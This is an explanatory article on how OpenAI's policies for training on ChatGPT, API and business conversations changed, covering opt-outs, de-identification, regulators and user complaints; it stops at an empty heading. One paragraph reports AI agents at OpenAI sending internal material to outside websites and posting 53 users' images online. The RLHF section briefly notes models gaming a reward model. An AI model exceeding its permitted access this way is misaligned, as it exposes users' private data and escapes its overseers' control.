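# How OpenAI's policies on training with ChatGPT user conversations changed over time

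## What does it mean to train a model on a conversation?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. When a user types a question or an instruction, a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another, produces the reply. OpenAI stores these exchanges and uses some of them to improve its later models. Which ones it may use depends on the type of account and the user's settings, and OpenAI has changed these rules several times.

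OpenAI may train its models on what people write in its individual services (free and paid ChatGPT accounts held by individuals) unless they opt out, which makes this an opt-out default. It does not train on content from its business services unless the customer agrees, which is an opt-in default. The business services are ChatGPT's plans for organisations and the API, which developers use to send requests from their own programs to OpenAI's models. Both rules appear in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), in the version of 13 March, and in its *Data controls in ChatGPT* as it read in November 2026. The business rule dates from March 2023.

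Both rules concern training, which is a different thing from storing a conversation or reading it.

### Pre-training, post-training and the reward signal

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and code that uses them to turn text into a prediction. Training the model means adjusting those numbers using data so that its later answers change. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, in its July 2026 wording, gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early on, the model's guesses are close to random. After each guess, the training program checks the actual next word and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. The guesses become good over millions of sentences.

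Pre-training, the first and largest stage, is this exercise on a vast collection of text. OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code section 3111*, a legal disclosure, puts the company's datasets at trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A model that has only been pre-trained can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if continuing a list in an exam paper.

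Post-training uses example answers, ratings and rewards to turn the pre-trained model into a useful assistant. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025), a chart of the whole process as of August 2025, lists users "whose data control settings allow model improvements" among the people whose feedback OpenAI uses in post-training. For pre-training, OpenAI says it "primarily" uses public data and data from partners, which leaves open the possibility that it uses chats there too.

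The most detailed published account of how OpenAI post-trained a model on customers' text dates from 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps.

The contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts (a prompt is whatever the user typed), and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors looked at between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them. From the rankings the researchers trained a separate program, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number. They tuned it so that the gap between two numbers predicts the human choice: if answers A and B score $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is

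$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one, and an answer that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance of being preferred. In the last step, the assistant model answered new prompts, the reward model gave each answer a score, called the reward signal, and an algorithm adjusted the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers also deducted points when the assistant's writing differed greatly from how it wrote before this step, because a model trained only to raise its score tends to produce answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

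In each of these steps, the customer's text served as the question, and a contractor or the model itself wrote the answer. The model did not learn to imitate the customer. In the last step, nobody needed to write or rate anything for the individual prompt.

### The InstructGPT dataset

Most of the prompts came from customers using the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models by hand. Every time a user there switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI showed an alert explaining that it could use the prompts to train future versions. It had also posted a message about this on its Slack channel for developers when it launched the test version. Ouyang and colleagues left out all production traffic, the requests that customers' own products sent through the API, because in the Playground "it was easier to get informed consent". The alert did not ask for permission, however. As far as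 the researchers describe the arrangement, customers who objected could only avoid those models.

OpenAI removed prompts containing personally identifying details from the training set, capped each organisation at roughly 200 prompts, and excluded from the training data any customers whose prompts it used for testing.

| Training step | Prompts from customers | Prompts from contractors |
|---|---|---|
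| Example answers | 1,430 | 11,295 |
| Rankings for the reward model | 26,584 | 6,623 |
| Training on the reward signal | 31,144 | none |

Customers thus supplied about 11% of the prompts in the first step, 80% in the second and all of them in the last. The first figure is low because people rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, which handled them badly, so contractors had to write some before there was a model that could follow them well. The customers' share was also small in absolute terms. Each customer contributed six prompts on average in the last step, which implies a little over 5,000 customers.

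After fine-tuning on this small dataset, an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters gave answers that contractors preferred to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the customers' prompts and how much came from the contractors' work on them.

### From the chat window to the training run

Suppose a tenant with a free ChatGPT account pastes in a letter to her landlord about a leaking roof and asks for a firmer version. The letter contains her name, address and bank account number.

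OpenAI first stores the chat on its own systems or those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. The chat stays in the user's history until she deletes it.

She has an individual account, so the letter is eligible for training unless she has turned off a setting named "Improve the model for everyone", which is on by default. The letter would not be eligible if she had used Temporary Chat, a mode whose conversations OpenAI keeps out of history and training. There are exceptions, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which can make a whole conversation eligible even after a user opts out. OpenAI writes only that it "may" train on eligible content, which does not commit it to using any particular amount.

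Before training on an eligible chat, OpenAI de-identifies it. According to OpenAI's August 2025 chart, the company separates the conversation from the account and filters out identifying information. It has built a tool called Privacy Filter to mask personal details in training data, and released a version for public use on 22 April 2026 (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *OpenAI's New Privacy Filter*, 2026). In the announcement's example, an e-mail about a product launch, the tool replaces the names, launch date, file number, e-mail address and phone number with placeholders and leaves the rest unchanged. It would presumably mask the name, address and account number in the tenant's letter but leave the mention of the leaking roof.

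On one standard test the tool caught 98% of the personal details, but OpenAI warns that it can miss unusual identifiers and is "not an anonymization tool". A filter of this kind also cannot do much about a story that identifies the person telling it without naming them. OpenAI says it uses a fine-tuned version of the tool in its own work but does not specify where. In *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in*, as of November 2026, the company promises to remove personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible", and it acknowledges in the California disclosure that some of its data may include personal information.

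An incident in September 2026 showed how de-identification works in practice. AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) had sent material from the company's training and testing systems to outside websites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reported 53 instances in which images from ChatGPT users were posted to image-hosting sites. All came from people who had not opted out of training. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) adds that the images had passed through a filter meant to remove the link to their owners. That would explain why OpenAI could neither identify the people affected nor warn them directly, as Begeek's *Des images d'utilisateurs d'OpenAI publiées sans autorisation* (2026) reports. Even without a link to an account, a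 picture may still show everything it did before. The Brussels Times describes these users as having "agreed" to the use of their data, but under an opt-out default, this may mean only that they never changed a setting.

OpenAI says least about what happens next to the tenant's letter, but the InstructGPT work gives the likely possibilities. A contractor might write an ideal answer to her request or rank several answers that a model has produced. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it may send portions of content to service providers for "data annotation", the industry's term for such labelling. Her request might also be used on its own, with one model answering it and a reward model scoring the answer. Or it might become a test case. OpenAI says that the API data organisations choose to share helps to "measure model quality" as well as to inform training, and there is no obvious technical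 reason why a consumer's chat could not be used to measure quality too. A test case does not change the model's weights, but it can influence which version the company releases.

If the letter becomes training material, the training program processes it in a large batch with other examples and uses the whole batch to calculate how much to change each weight. OpenAI eventually releases the adjusted model, and the letter very slightly affects the answers it gives everyone, including the landlord.

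### Storage, human review, memory and training

Users often take one of these for another, and the confusion has consequences, because each has its own controls.

Retention is how long OpenAI keeps a conversation, and it is separate from training. OpenAI explained in November 2026 that turning off "Improve the model for everyone" does not delete saved chats. Similarly, OpenAI does not train on Temporary Chat conversations but may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

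Human review means that an employee or contractor reads the conversation. In October 2026 OpenAI gave four reasons authorised people may do this: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve the models. Opting out removes only the last. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reported from leaked documents that people were reading real ChatGPT prompts for that last purpose, some of them with sensitive personal content. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), the company acknowledges that reviewers may still see some sensitive information. Contractors were already seeing such content when they worked on InstructGPT, where they marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive.

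ChatGPT's memory feature carries facts about a user from one chat to the next. If the tenant mentions that she has two children, ChatGPT may save this and use it a month later. This doesn't change the model's weights. The program supplies the saved fact to the model along with her new question, and other users never receive it. Within a single chat, too, what ChatGPT appears to learn comes from the earlier messages, and its weights stay the same. Memory and model training are, as OpenAI says, "separate settings", but OpenAI can train on saved memories if "Improve the model for everyone" is on, according to the September 2026 wording of its *Your Year with ChatGPT*. Deleting a chat does not delete the memories that came from it, as OpenAI noted in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* when it introduced the feature in February 2024.

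Training is the only one of the four that alters the model for everybody, and the only one that a user cannot afterwards reverse.

### Why a later refusal does not undo training

If the tenant opts out a year later, OpenAI promises not to train on their new conversations. It makes no definite promise about older ones, including any it has not yet used for training.

She can also delete the letter. Under the 24 August version of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company then removes it within 30 days, unless it must keep it for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified it and separated it from her account for training. In that last case, a copy without her name remains in a training set, and OpenAI can't use a request from her account to find that copy because the two are no longer linked.

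Even if OpenAI found and destroyed the copy, a model already trained on it would not change. Training on the letter made tiny changes to a huge number of weights, and every later example changed those same weights again, starting from values the letter had helped to set. An engineer therefore couldn't look up the tenant's contribution and erase it. To remove it exactly, OpenAI would have to go back to a version of the model from before the letter and repeat all the later training without it, at great expense, for one chat among a great many.

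OpenAI concludes from the same facts that its models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on". This is a fair description of how a model works, since it contains numbers and no archive of texts, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will never repeat its training text. OpenAI itself removes duplicates from the training data and gives its models further post-training to lower that risk, and Ouyang and colleagues listed leaks of private data among the known risks of language models. Removing duplicates helps because a model is more likely to repeat a passage that occurs many times in its training data. A single letter with the name masked is unlikely to resurface, though nobody outside the company can check how well the masking worked.

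Some privacy laws, including the European Union's GDPR, give people a further remedy. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how to ask the company to stop certain personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI can grant such a request without removing anything from the model's weights.

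## Why did OpenAI stop training on API and business data by default?

Training on a text is hard to undo, so a customer depends on the rule in force when it sends the text. OpenAI changed its rule for the API on 1 March 2023. Before then, it could use what customers sent through the API to improve its models unless they had opted out, much as it can with individual ChatGPT users today. The InstructGPT researchers chose not to use traffic from customers' own products, but the policy allowed OpenAI to use it.

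Developers had long complained that the old policy endangered privacy and let OpenAI profit from their data, according to TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, published on the day of the change.

### The two changes of 1 March 2023

In the new version of its *API data usage policies*, OpenAI promised not to use data sent through the API to train or improve its models unless the customer explicitly decided to share it. It also promised to keep API data for abuse monitoring for no more than 30 days and then delete it, "unless otherwise required by law".

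A separate rule covered files that customers uploaded for fine-tuning (further training of a model on the customer's own examples). OpenAI kept these files until the customer deleted them and used them only to train that customer's version of the model.

During the 30 days, a limited number of employees and outside contractors could read stored data to investigate suspected abuse. Enterprise customers with low-risk uses could ask OpenAI to store nothing. Under the legal exception, a court order can extend the 30 days. In mid-2026, OpenAI still warned on its model improvement page that "recent legal developments" might affect retention in some services.

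OpenAI admitted that data sent before 1 March "may have been used for improvements" if the customer had not opted out. It did not say how much data or which models were involved, and it did not offer to remove the older data from its training sets. A company that had used the API in 2022 without opting out could not tell from this whether its prompts had been used for training.

OpenAI made the same distinction in its terms of use of 14 March 2023. It stated that it did not use API content to develop or improve its services, but that it could use content from its other services, which included ChatGPT. People who objected could opt out by filling in a form, though OpenAI warned that this might make the services less able to handle their particular needs.

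### The reasons OpenAI's leaders gave

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the change on Twitter the same day, writing that the company did not train on API data and had made its terms "more developer-friendly" (Gizmodo, 2023). Greg Brockman, the company's president, told TechCrunch that OpenAI rewrote its terms because of customer feedback and the emerging legal challenges around generative AI. He said one of its biggest concerns was how to become "super friendly to developers", because it wanted to be a platform on which others could build businesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, also presented the change as a response to six months of feedback from API customers.

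Altman told CNBC in May 2023 that OpenAI had changed its plans because "customers clearly want us not to train on their data," as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI No Longer Relies On API Customer Data To Train ChatGPT*.

In all these accounts, OpenAI changed the policy mainly because of what customers wanted. Only Brockman mentioned the law, and he named no case in the published remarks. Neither man described training on customers' data as wrong, which is consistent with OpenAI's decision to keep training on individual users' data.

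When OpenAI changed its API policy, Altman posted about it, OpenAI put it first in a list of improvements for developers, and at least two technology news sites covered it that day. CNBC, citing records in the Internet Archive, reported in May that OpenAI had changed its terms "quietly", which is a poor description of the API change. Altman also told CNBC that OpenAI hadn't trained on any API data "for a while". According to the dates in the policy, that was about two months, and his statement left out customers who had opted in.

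OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to give developers what they wanted. On 1 March 2023 it also began selling the model behind ChatGPT through the API, at a tenth of the price of its existing GPT-3.5 models. OpenAI's named early customers included Instacart, Shopify and Snap, whose Snapchat app had 750 million monthly users. A company like Snap sends OpenAI its users' messages, and the March 2023 terms made such customers responsible for any privacy notices and consents the law required. Under the old default, OpenAI could have trained on those messages if the customer forgot to opt out. TechCrunch wrote that OpenAI was under growing pressure to turn a profit after a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft, and reportedly expected to make only $200 million in 2023.

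OpenAI probably also gave up less than it would have a year earlier, because it could still train on ChatGPT users' conversations. ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to Gizmodo. This explanation is an inference from the timing, and Altman and Brockman did not give it as a reason.

Some large companies were meanwhile restricting how their staff used chatbots. Neowin's *OpenAI no longer uses API customer data to train its LLMs* reported in May 2023 that Samsung had banned staff from using such tools, and that Amazon had reportedly warned employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT in case it turned up in answers. These cases show how worried businesses were, but they don't explain the API rule very well, because both companies were worried about what employees typed into chatbots, and the new rule did not cover ChatGPT.

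### From the API to ChatGPT at work

On 25 April 2023, OpenAI introduced a switch for turning off chat history. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data* (2023) confirms the date. In the post announcing the switch, OpenAI also promised ChatGPT Business, a subscription for professionals and companies that would follow the API's data policy.

The first such plan launched on 28 August 2023 under another name, ChatGPT Enterprise. In *Introducing ChatGPT Enterprise* (2023), OpenAI promised not to train on customers' business data or conversations, and said that teams in more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies had adopted ChatGPT. According to a footnote, that figure was the share of companies with accounts registered to corporate e-mail addresses, so a company could count even if only a few employees had signed up. Still, it shows that staff at most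 of the largest American companies were already using ChatGPT before OpenAI sold a version that excluded their conversations from training by default.

OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), dated the same day, covered both the API and ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI promised to "not use Customer Content to develop or improve the Services" and agreed to treat that content as confidential information. Because these were contract terms, a customer could take OpenAI to arbitration for breaking them. OpenAI could still change the terms, but it had to give at least 30 days' notice if it judged that an update materially affected customers.

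OpenAI launched ChatGPT Team, a plan smaller organisations could buy online, on 10 January 2024, according to the date on its post, reproduced by ForkLog (2024). It made the same promise about training for Team as for Enterprise. The law firm Proskauer called the plan a possible "game changer" for small businesses, which could now get the business terms without an enterprise contract.

ChatGPT Edu, a version for universities, followed at the end of May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported the launch on 31 May, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Edu* again ruled out training on conversations and data. OpenAI later renamed Team as ChatGPT Business, a name it had first announced in April 2023. Its enterprise privacy page used the new name by 8 January 2026, but its page on model improvement still used the old one that March.

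On that January page, OpenAI promised not to train by default on data from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu, ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Teachers and the API. The OpenAI Services Agreement now covers most of these products. In the version of 1 May 2025, OpenAI promised not to use customer content to improve its services "unless Customer explicitly agrees to such use". The equivalent clause in 2023 did not include this exception. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded the same wording in 2026 and reported that the agreement in force in May 2026 dated from 1 December 2025.

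### How business data can still enter training

Organisations once had to fill in a form to share their API data with OpenAI. They now use a settings page, where only an owner of the organisation's account can make changes. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, as it read in September 2026, describes three settings. All are off by default, and an owner can turn each on for the whole organisation or for selected projects.

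| Setting | What OpenAI receives | What the organisation may get in return |
|---|---|---|
| Playground feedback | The conversation up to the answer a user marks thumbs-down, with any uploaded files | No reward listed |
| Evaluation and fine-tuning data | Tests the organisation runs on models, and examples it trains them on | Up to seven free test runs a week, and a discount on using some fine-tuned models |
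| Inputs and outputs | Prompts and answers from the chosen projects | Free daily tokens, if eligible |

In December 2024, OpenAI began offering free tokens to organisations that shared their prompts and answers. They could get up to 11 million tokens a day, 1 million on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones, which is very roughly 8 million words of English. OpenAI planned to end the programme in February 2025, then moved the end to April. It later kept the programme going, in OpenAI's *Good News! Extended*, with quotas a quarter as large for accounts in the two lowest usage tiers. The offer was still open in September 2026. OpenAI evidently thinks the programme is worth its cost, but free usage also attracts developers, so the size of the offer doesn't show how much OpenAI values the data alone.

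Customers with Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI stores none of their API content, cannot use any of the three sharing settings. Enterprise customers cannot share inputs and outputs.

People who use a service built on the API may have no say in whether OpenAI trains on their messages. Suppose the tenant's letting agency runs a help service built on the API, and she writes to it about the leaking roof. OpenAI does not train on her message by default, but it may do so if the agency turns on sharing for that project, whatever she has chosen in her own ChatGPT account. OpenAI requires the agency to confirm that it has the necessary permissions and asks it not to share sensitive or confidential information. The agency is responsible for applying those rules.

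Business data can also leave the protected services when a company builds an app that sends information, such as a customer's order history, into a ChatGPT conversation. Under OpenAI's terms for app developers, the user's own terms with OpenAI then govern how it uses that information, which may include improving its services. An order history that appears in a personal chat may therefore be eligible for training even if the retailer has never agreed to share its API data.

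OpenAI Academy, the company's free learning site, is another exception. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* of 13 November 2026, an organisation's business agreement does not apply there, even when an employee signs in with a work account. The agreement also does not cover a contract that an employee pastes into a personal ChatGPT account.

### Does paying buy privacy?

ChatGPT Plus and Pro are subscriptions for individuals, so they have the same opt-out default as free accounts. Slashdot's summary of Altman's interview said that OpenAI no longer trained on "paying customer data", which is wrong about this large group of paying customers, but many people still remember the rule that way.

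When ChatGPT Team came out, it cost $25 to $30 a month, slightly more than Plus, according to ForkLog. Both plans gave access to GPT-4. If a consultant typed a client's figures into Plus, OpenAI could train on them unless the consultant had opted out, whereas it did not train on Team conversations by default.

The API rule didn't depend on payment either. The promise in OpenAI's March 2023 terms covered all API content, and those terms also mentioned credits for free-tier users. Paying organisations can still let OpenAI train on their data, and they need a positive account balance to use the free tokens they receive for sharing it.

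Plus and Pro subscribers can opt out of training in their settings, which puts them in the same position as business customers on this point, but only if they know the setting exists. Someone who read only OpenAI's pages for businesses might not realise there was anything to opt out of. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* listed public internet material, data from partners and information from OpenAI's own researchers as the sources used to train its models. It left out individual users' ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI had confirmed using on its page about model improvement three months earlier.

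## How have the choices of individual ChatGPT users changed?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the service had no setting for refusing training. By 2026, users could turn training off in a few seconds without losing other features. Training remained on by default throughout, but OpenAI changed, in several steps, how hard it was to opt out and what users gave up by doing so.

### The opt-out form

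ChatGPT at first had no setting that let users keep their prompts out of training, but OpenAI had a separate opt-out form by March 2023 at the latest, when its terms of use mentioned one. BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade* (spring 2024) says that users at first could not keep their prompts out of training, which is true of the settings but leaves out the form. According to Proskauer's *OpenAI Eases Procedure to Opt-Out of Inputs Being Used for Training Purposes* (2023), the law firm had already pointed organisations worried about confidential information to the form.

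The text of OpenAI's *User Content Opt Out Request*, apparently as it stood by August 2023, survives in teaching material from Texas A&M University. The form covered ChatGPT and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. In it, OpenAI told users, "We remove any personally identifiable information" from data intended to improve its models, a promise it later weakened.

The opt-out form was on a separate web page, and most users probably didn't know it existed. OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*, as it read in late 2025, confirmed that these early opt-outs, whether made through the form or the support team, still applied to the account.

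### Italy's block

At the end of March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people what it collected, had no evident legal basis for using so much personal data to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by closing ChatGPT to users in Italy.

In April the Garante set out its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it used personal data in training and give people a way to object, even if they had never used ChatGPT. It also had to add age checks and choose a proper legal basis for training. The Garante accepted either consent or "legitimate interests". Under European law, the second lets a company use personal data without asking first if its reasons outweigh the harm to the people concerned and those people can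 object. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

OpenAI chose the second ground and still relied on it in its Europe privacy policy of 4 June 2026. European users therefore have the same opt-out default as everyone else, but they also have a legal right to object to processing on this ground. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), as updated on 10 September, lists no equivalent right, and OpenAI offers Americans the same setting as a matter of company policy.

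In December 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data before settling on a legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal, so the fine may since have been reduced or overturned.

### The switch of April 2023

On 25 April 2023, three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave all users an opt-out switch in ChatGPT's settings. BGR credits "pressure from regulators" for the company's first privacy controls, and the timing fits. OpenAI did not mention Italy in the announcement. It said it hoped the switch would be easier to use than the existing opt-out process.

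The switch, later named "Chat History & Training", controlled both chat history and training. If a user turned it off, OpenAI would not train on conversations started from then on, but those conversations also would not appear in the history sidebar. OpenAI kept them for 30 days, reviewed them only when needed to check for abuse, and then permanently deleted them.

The tenant with the leaking roof could have kept her letter out of training, but she could not have returned to the draft a week later to ask ChatGPT for a sterner one. Anyone whose work with ChatGPT took more than one sitting had a good reason to leave the switch on.

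Users could also keep their chat history and opt out of training by clicking "do not train on my content" in OpenAI's privacy portal, a website for exercising data rights. BGR's reviewer did this in early November 2023 and complained of having to hunt for the option. Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT* says that the portal route was buried in OpenAI's documentation and that the company did not promote it. So for months OpenAI could store an account's chats without training on them, and did not need to combine the two. Its April announcement gave no reason for combining them.

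Users may also have forgotten that OpenAI could train on their chats unless they refused. Beebom observed that ChatGPT warned people only once, when they first joined, that reviewers might read their chats and that they should therefore not share sensitive information.

### Keeping the history

On 30 April 2024, OpenAI separated the chat history and training settings for Free and Plus users, so they could see their chat history whether or not they allowed training. It announced the change in a post on X, with no formal announcement, and promised that earlier opt-outs would remain in force. The change was released on the web first, with mobile to follow.

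OpenAI also renamed the setting "Improve the model for everyone". The old name had described what users were switching off. BGR interpreted the new one as a message to users to keep supplying data.

In another post that day, OpenAI pointed users to Temporary Chat for one-off conversations. This mode works much like the 2023 switch, except that the user loses history for one conversation at a time rather than for the whole account. A temporary chat also doesn't use or create memories, though any custom instructions (standing requests about how ChatGPT should answer) still apply.

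BGR's reviewer wanted to choose individual chats to share for training and withhold the rest, an option OpenAI did not offer. Temporary Chat comes close, but users have to decide before they start typing, and they lose the record of the conversation.

For part of 2025, OpenAI could not keep its promise to delete temporary chats after 30 days. In May, the judge in the New York Times's lawsuit over OpenAI's use of its journalism ordered the company to preserve its output logs. Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and API outputs for paying customers, which OpenAI had until then kept for 30 days. The court later ended the order, although some users remained affected, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users’ deleted chats* (10 October 2025). The order made OpenAI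 store conversations for longer but gave it no new permission to train on them.

### Signed-out users, teenagers and Codex

OpenAI also lets people use ChatGPT without an account. By late 2025, these users could turn off "Improve the model for everyone" from a menu in the corner of the web page. An account holder's choice applies on every device, but a choice made without an account probably lasts only as long as the browser's cookies, because OpenAI says in its US privacy policy that it uses cookies to remember logged-out users' preferences.

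Parents can link their account to a teenager's and decide whether OpenAI may train on the teenager's conversations. OpenAI mentioned this control on its model improvement page in August 2026. A copy of the page from June does not mention it, though the control may already have existed. The page lists no exemption from the default for teenagers, so a parent who wants training off may need to change the setting.

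Voice conversations have their own control, according to OpenAI's June 2026 help page *What if I want to keep my history on*.

The main ChatGPT setting also covers tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But a separate setting controls training on "full environments", which presumably means the project files and tools that the agent works with as well as the messages. Users can change it only in the Codex settings, so a programmer who has opted out through both the main ChatGPT setting and the privacy portal may still need to check it.

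### How OpenAI reworded its promises

OpenAI rarely announces changes to its model improvement page, and some are significant. In the 2023 form, OpenAI said without qualification that it removed personally identifiable information, but in the version of 13 March 2026 it wrote that "we take steps to reduce the amount of personal information in our training datasets".

Three years later, OpenAI made users a weaker promise, though the new wording is almost certainly more accurate because OpenAI's own filter can miss details. It is less clear whether OpenAI had begun to leave more details in or was only describing the same imperfect filtering more honestly.

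OpenAI also changed how it describes consent. In March 2026, it said that its models improve "when you share your content with us". By June, this had become "when you allow your content to be used to train our models". The new wording is clearer about what happens to the content, although users can "allow" this just by not changing the setting.

The most important addition is the exception for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was missing from the March text but appeared by June. The exception may have existed before March, because OpenAI publishes this text on its main website and in its help centre and does not always update both together.

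The privacy policy changed less. In the September 2026 version, OpenAI says it may use content "to train the models that power ChatGPT" and links to instructions for opting out. OpenAI used the same sentence in May.

### What an opt-out leaves out

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT*, an August 2026 review of the setting, found no promise in the help pages about chats from before an opt-out. OpenAI's phrase "new conversations" also leaves unclear whether the opt-out covers a conversation that began before it and continues afterwards. OpenAI's 2023 promise to exclude conversations from training covered only those "started" with the switch off. Someone who has just opted out would do better to start a new chat than to continue an old one.

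The feedback exception is easier to trigger by accident. There is a sensible reason for it, since OpenAI can learn very little from a thumbs-down without the answer and the messages that led to it. But many people would expect to send only a complaint about one answer. If the tenant has opted out, pastes in her letter, and twenty messages later gives a clumsy paragraph a thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on everything from the letter onwards.

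The table shows what OpenAI could do with her letter under the rules of August 2026, depending on how she sent it. The last two rows follow from the opt-in default for business services.

| How she sends the letter | May OpenAI train on it? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Personal account, default settings | Yes | Opting out before starting the chat |
| Personal account, opted out | No | Rating any answer |
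| Personal account, opted out, with a thumbs-down | Yes, on the whole conversation | Leaving the answers unrated |
| Temporary Chat | No | Possibly a rating; OpenAI's wording is unclear |
| API | No | The API customer opting in |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | No | The organisation opting in |

A "yes" in the table means only that OpenAI may use the letter. That use could include a contractor reading it, as Cox reported happened in Project Lily.

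The opt-out covers conversations with OpenAI's support service, which OpenAI may train on only "if training is enabled in Settings". Notebookcheck calls thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback the only documented way for a complete chat to enter training after an opt-out, but wrongly says that support conversations work the same way. The opt-out also covers information from connected apps. If a user on a personal plan links Gmail or Google Drive to ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on information from those apps only while the main setting is on.

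OpenAI de-identifies personal data to analyse how people use its services and to conduct research, regardless of a user's training setting. In its US policy, OpenAI promises not to try to re-identify this data unless the law requires it.

OpenAI shows ads to people on the Free plan and on Go, a cheaper subscription, and may personalise them, depending on the user's advertising settings. It also receives information from advertisers, which can include a user's purchases. The advertising and training settings are separate, so opting out of training by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" does not turn off personalised ads, or vice versa.

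OpenAI's model improvement page does not include the share of users who have opted out. Without that figure, it is hard to judge how much the default matters in practice, though a company would have less reason to choose an opt-out if it expected most people to agree when asked.

### Did the setting turn itself back on?

In September 2026, users began to argue about whether the setting worked. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, a blog critical of the industry, collected statements from both sides.

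On 9 and 10 September, people on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, reported that they had turned training off and later found it on again. The person who started the thread said they had "made a careful note" of when they changed the setting. Another said they had turned it off the week before and found it on that morning. A third said they found it on after renewing a subscription and updating the app.

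But several other users in the same thread, notably in the European Union, said that their setting had stayed off for months or years. An OpenAI employee replied that the company took "painstaking care" over privacy, but did not explain the reports.

In a separate complaint on 9 September, the developer Edoardo Contente argued that having one opt-out in ChatGPT's settings and another in the privacy portal made it seem that OpenAI might train on the data of someone who had used only one. Thomas Sottiaux, answering for OpenAI, called this "flatly false". He said the two were "just two independent ways to opt-out" and that OpenAI respects the choice wherever a user makes it. OpenAI also states in its documentation that "either option is sufficient".

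Going by OpenAI's published rules, Sottiaux was right about ChatGPT conversations. But Contente's suspicion was reasonable, because in March 2026 a portal request also covered Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and the setting in ChatGPT did not. Neither the portal request nor the ChatGPT setting affects the full-environment setting in Codex.

His reply does not settle the Hacker News complaints, which were about whether an opt-out lasts. Contente was asking whether one opt-out is enough. The complaints are anecdotes, and some users may have misremembered their settings, or changed them on one account and checked another. But several people described the same thing, some after an update or a change of plan. A fault that resets the preference at those moments would explain both their reports and why other users saw no change. The AI Downside found no evidence that OpenAI was resetting preferences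 deliberately.

If the two routes are as independent as Sottiaux says, a portal request should remain in effect even if the setting in the app comes back on. The request would then be an easy precaution, although OpenAI says nobody needs both. It would not help with conversations that a user started before making the request, while the setting was on without their knowledge.

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed a leak of 53 user images. All of them came from users who had not opted out, which gave people a more concrete reason to check whether they had. Mills reported that the links to the images were unlisted, and that OpenAI had persuaded the hosts to remove most of them but was still trying to take down the rest.

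## How much do users' conversations matter to OpenAI's models?

OpenAI has trained on individual users' conversations by default since ChatGPT came out, despite a regulator's order, a fine and repeated complaints. It presumably thinks the conversations are worth having. Its executives often talk about the value of ChatGPT's users but seldom explain what makes them valuable. The claim that user data matters can mean four different things.

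OpenAI might use conversations as text for pre-training, alongside web pages and books. It might use them in post-training, as questions for the model to practise on or ratings for it to learn from. Its staff might use them to find out what ChatGPT does badly, then fix it with other data. Or conversations might be valuable because ChatGPT remembers them, which makes a user less likely to leave for a rival.

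Opting out covers only pre-training and post-training.

### Text for pre-training

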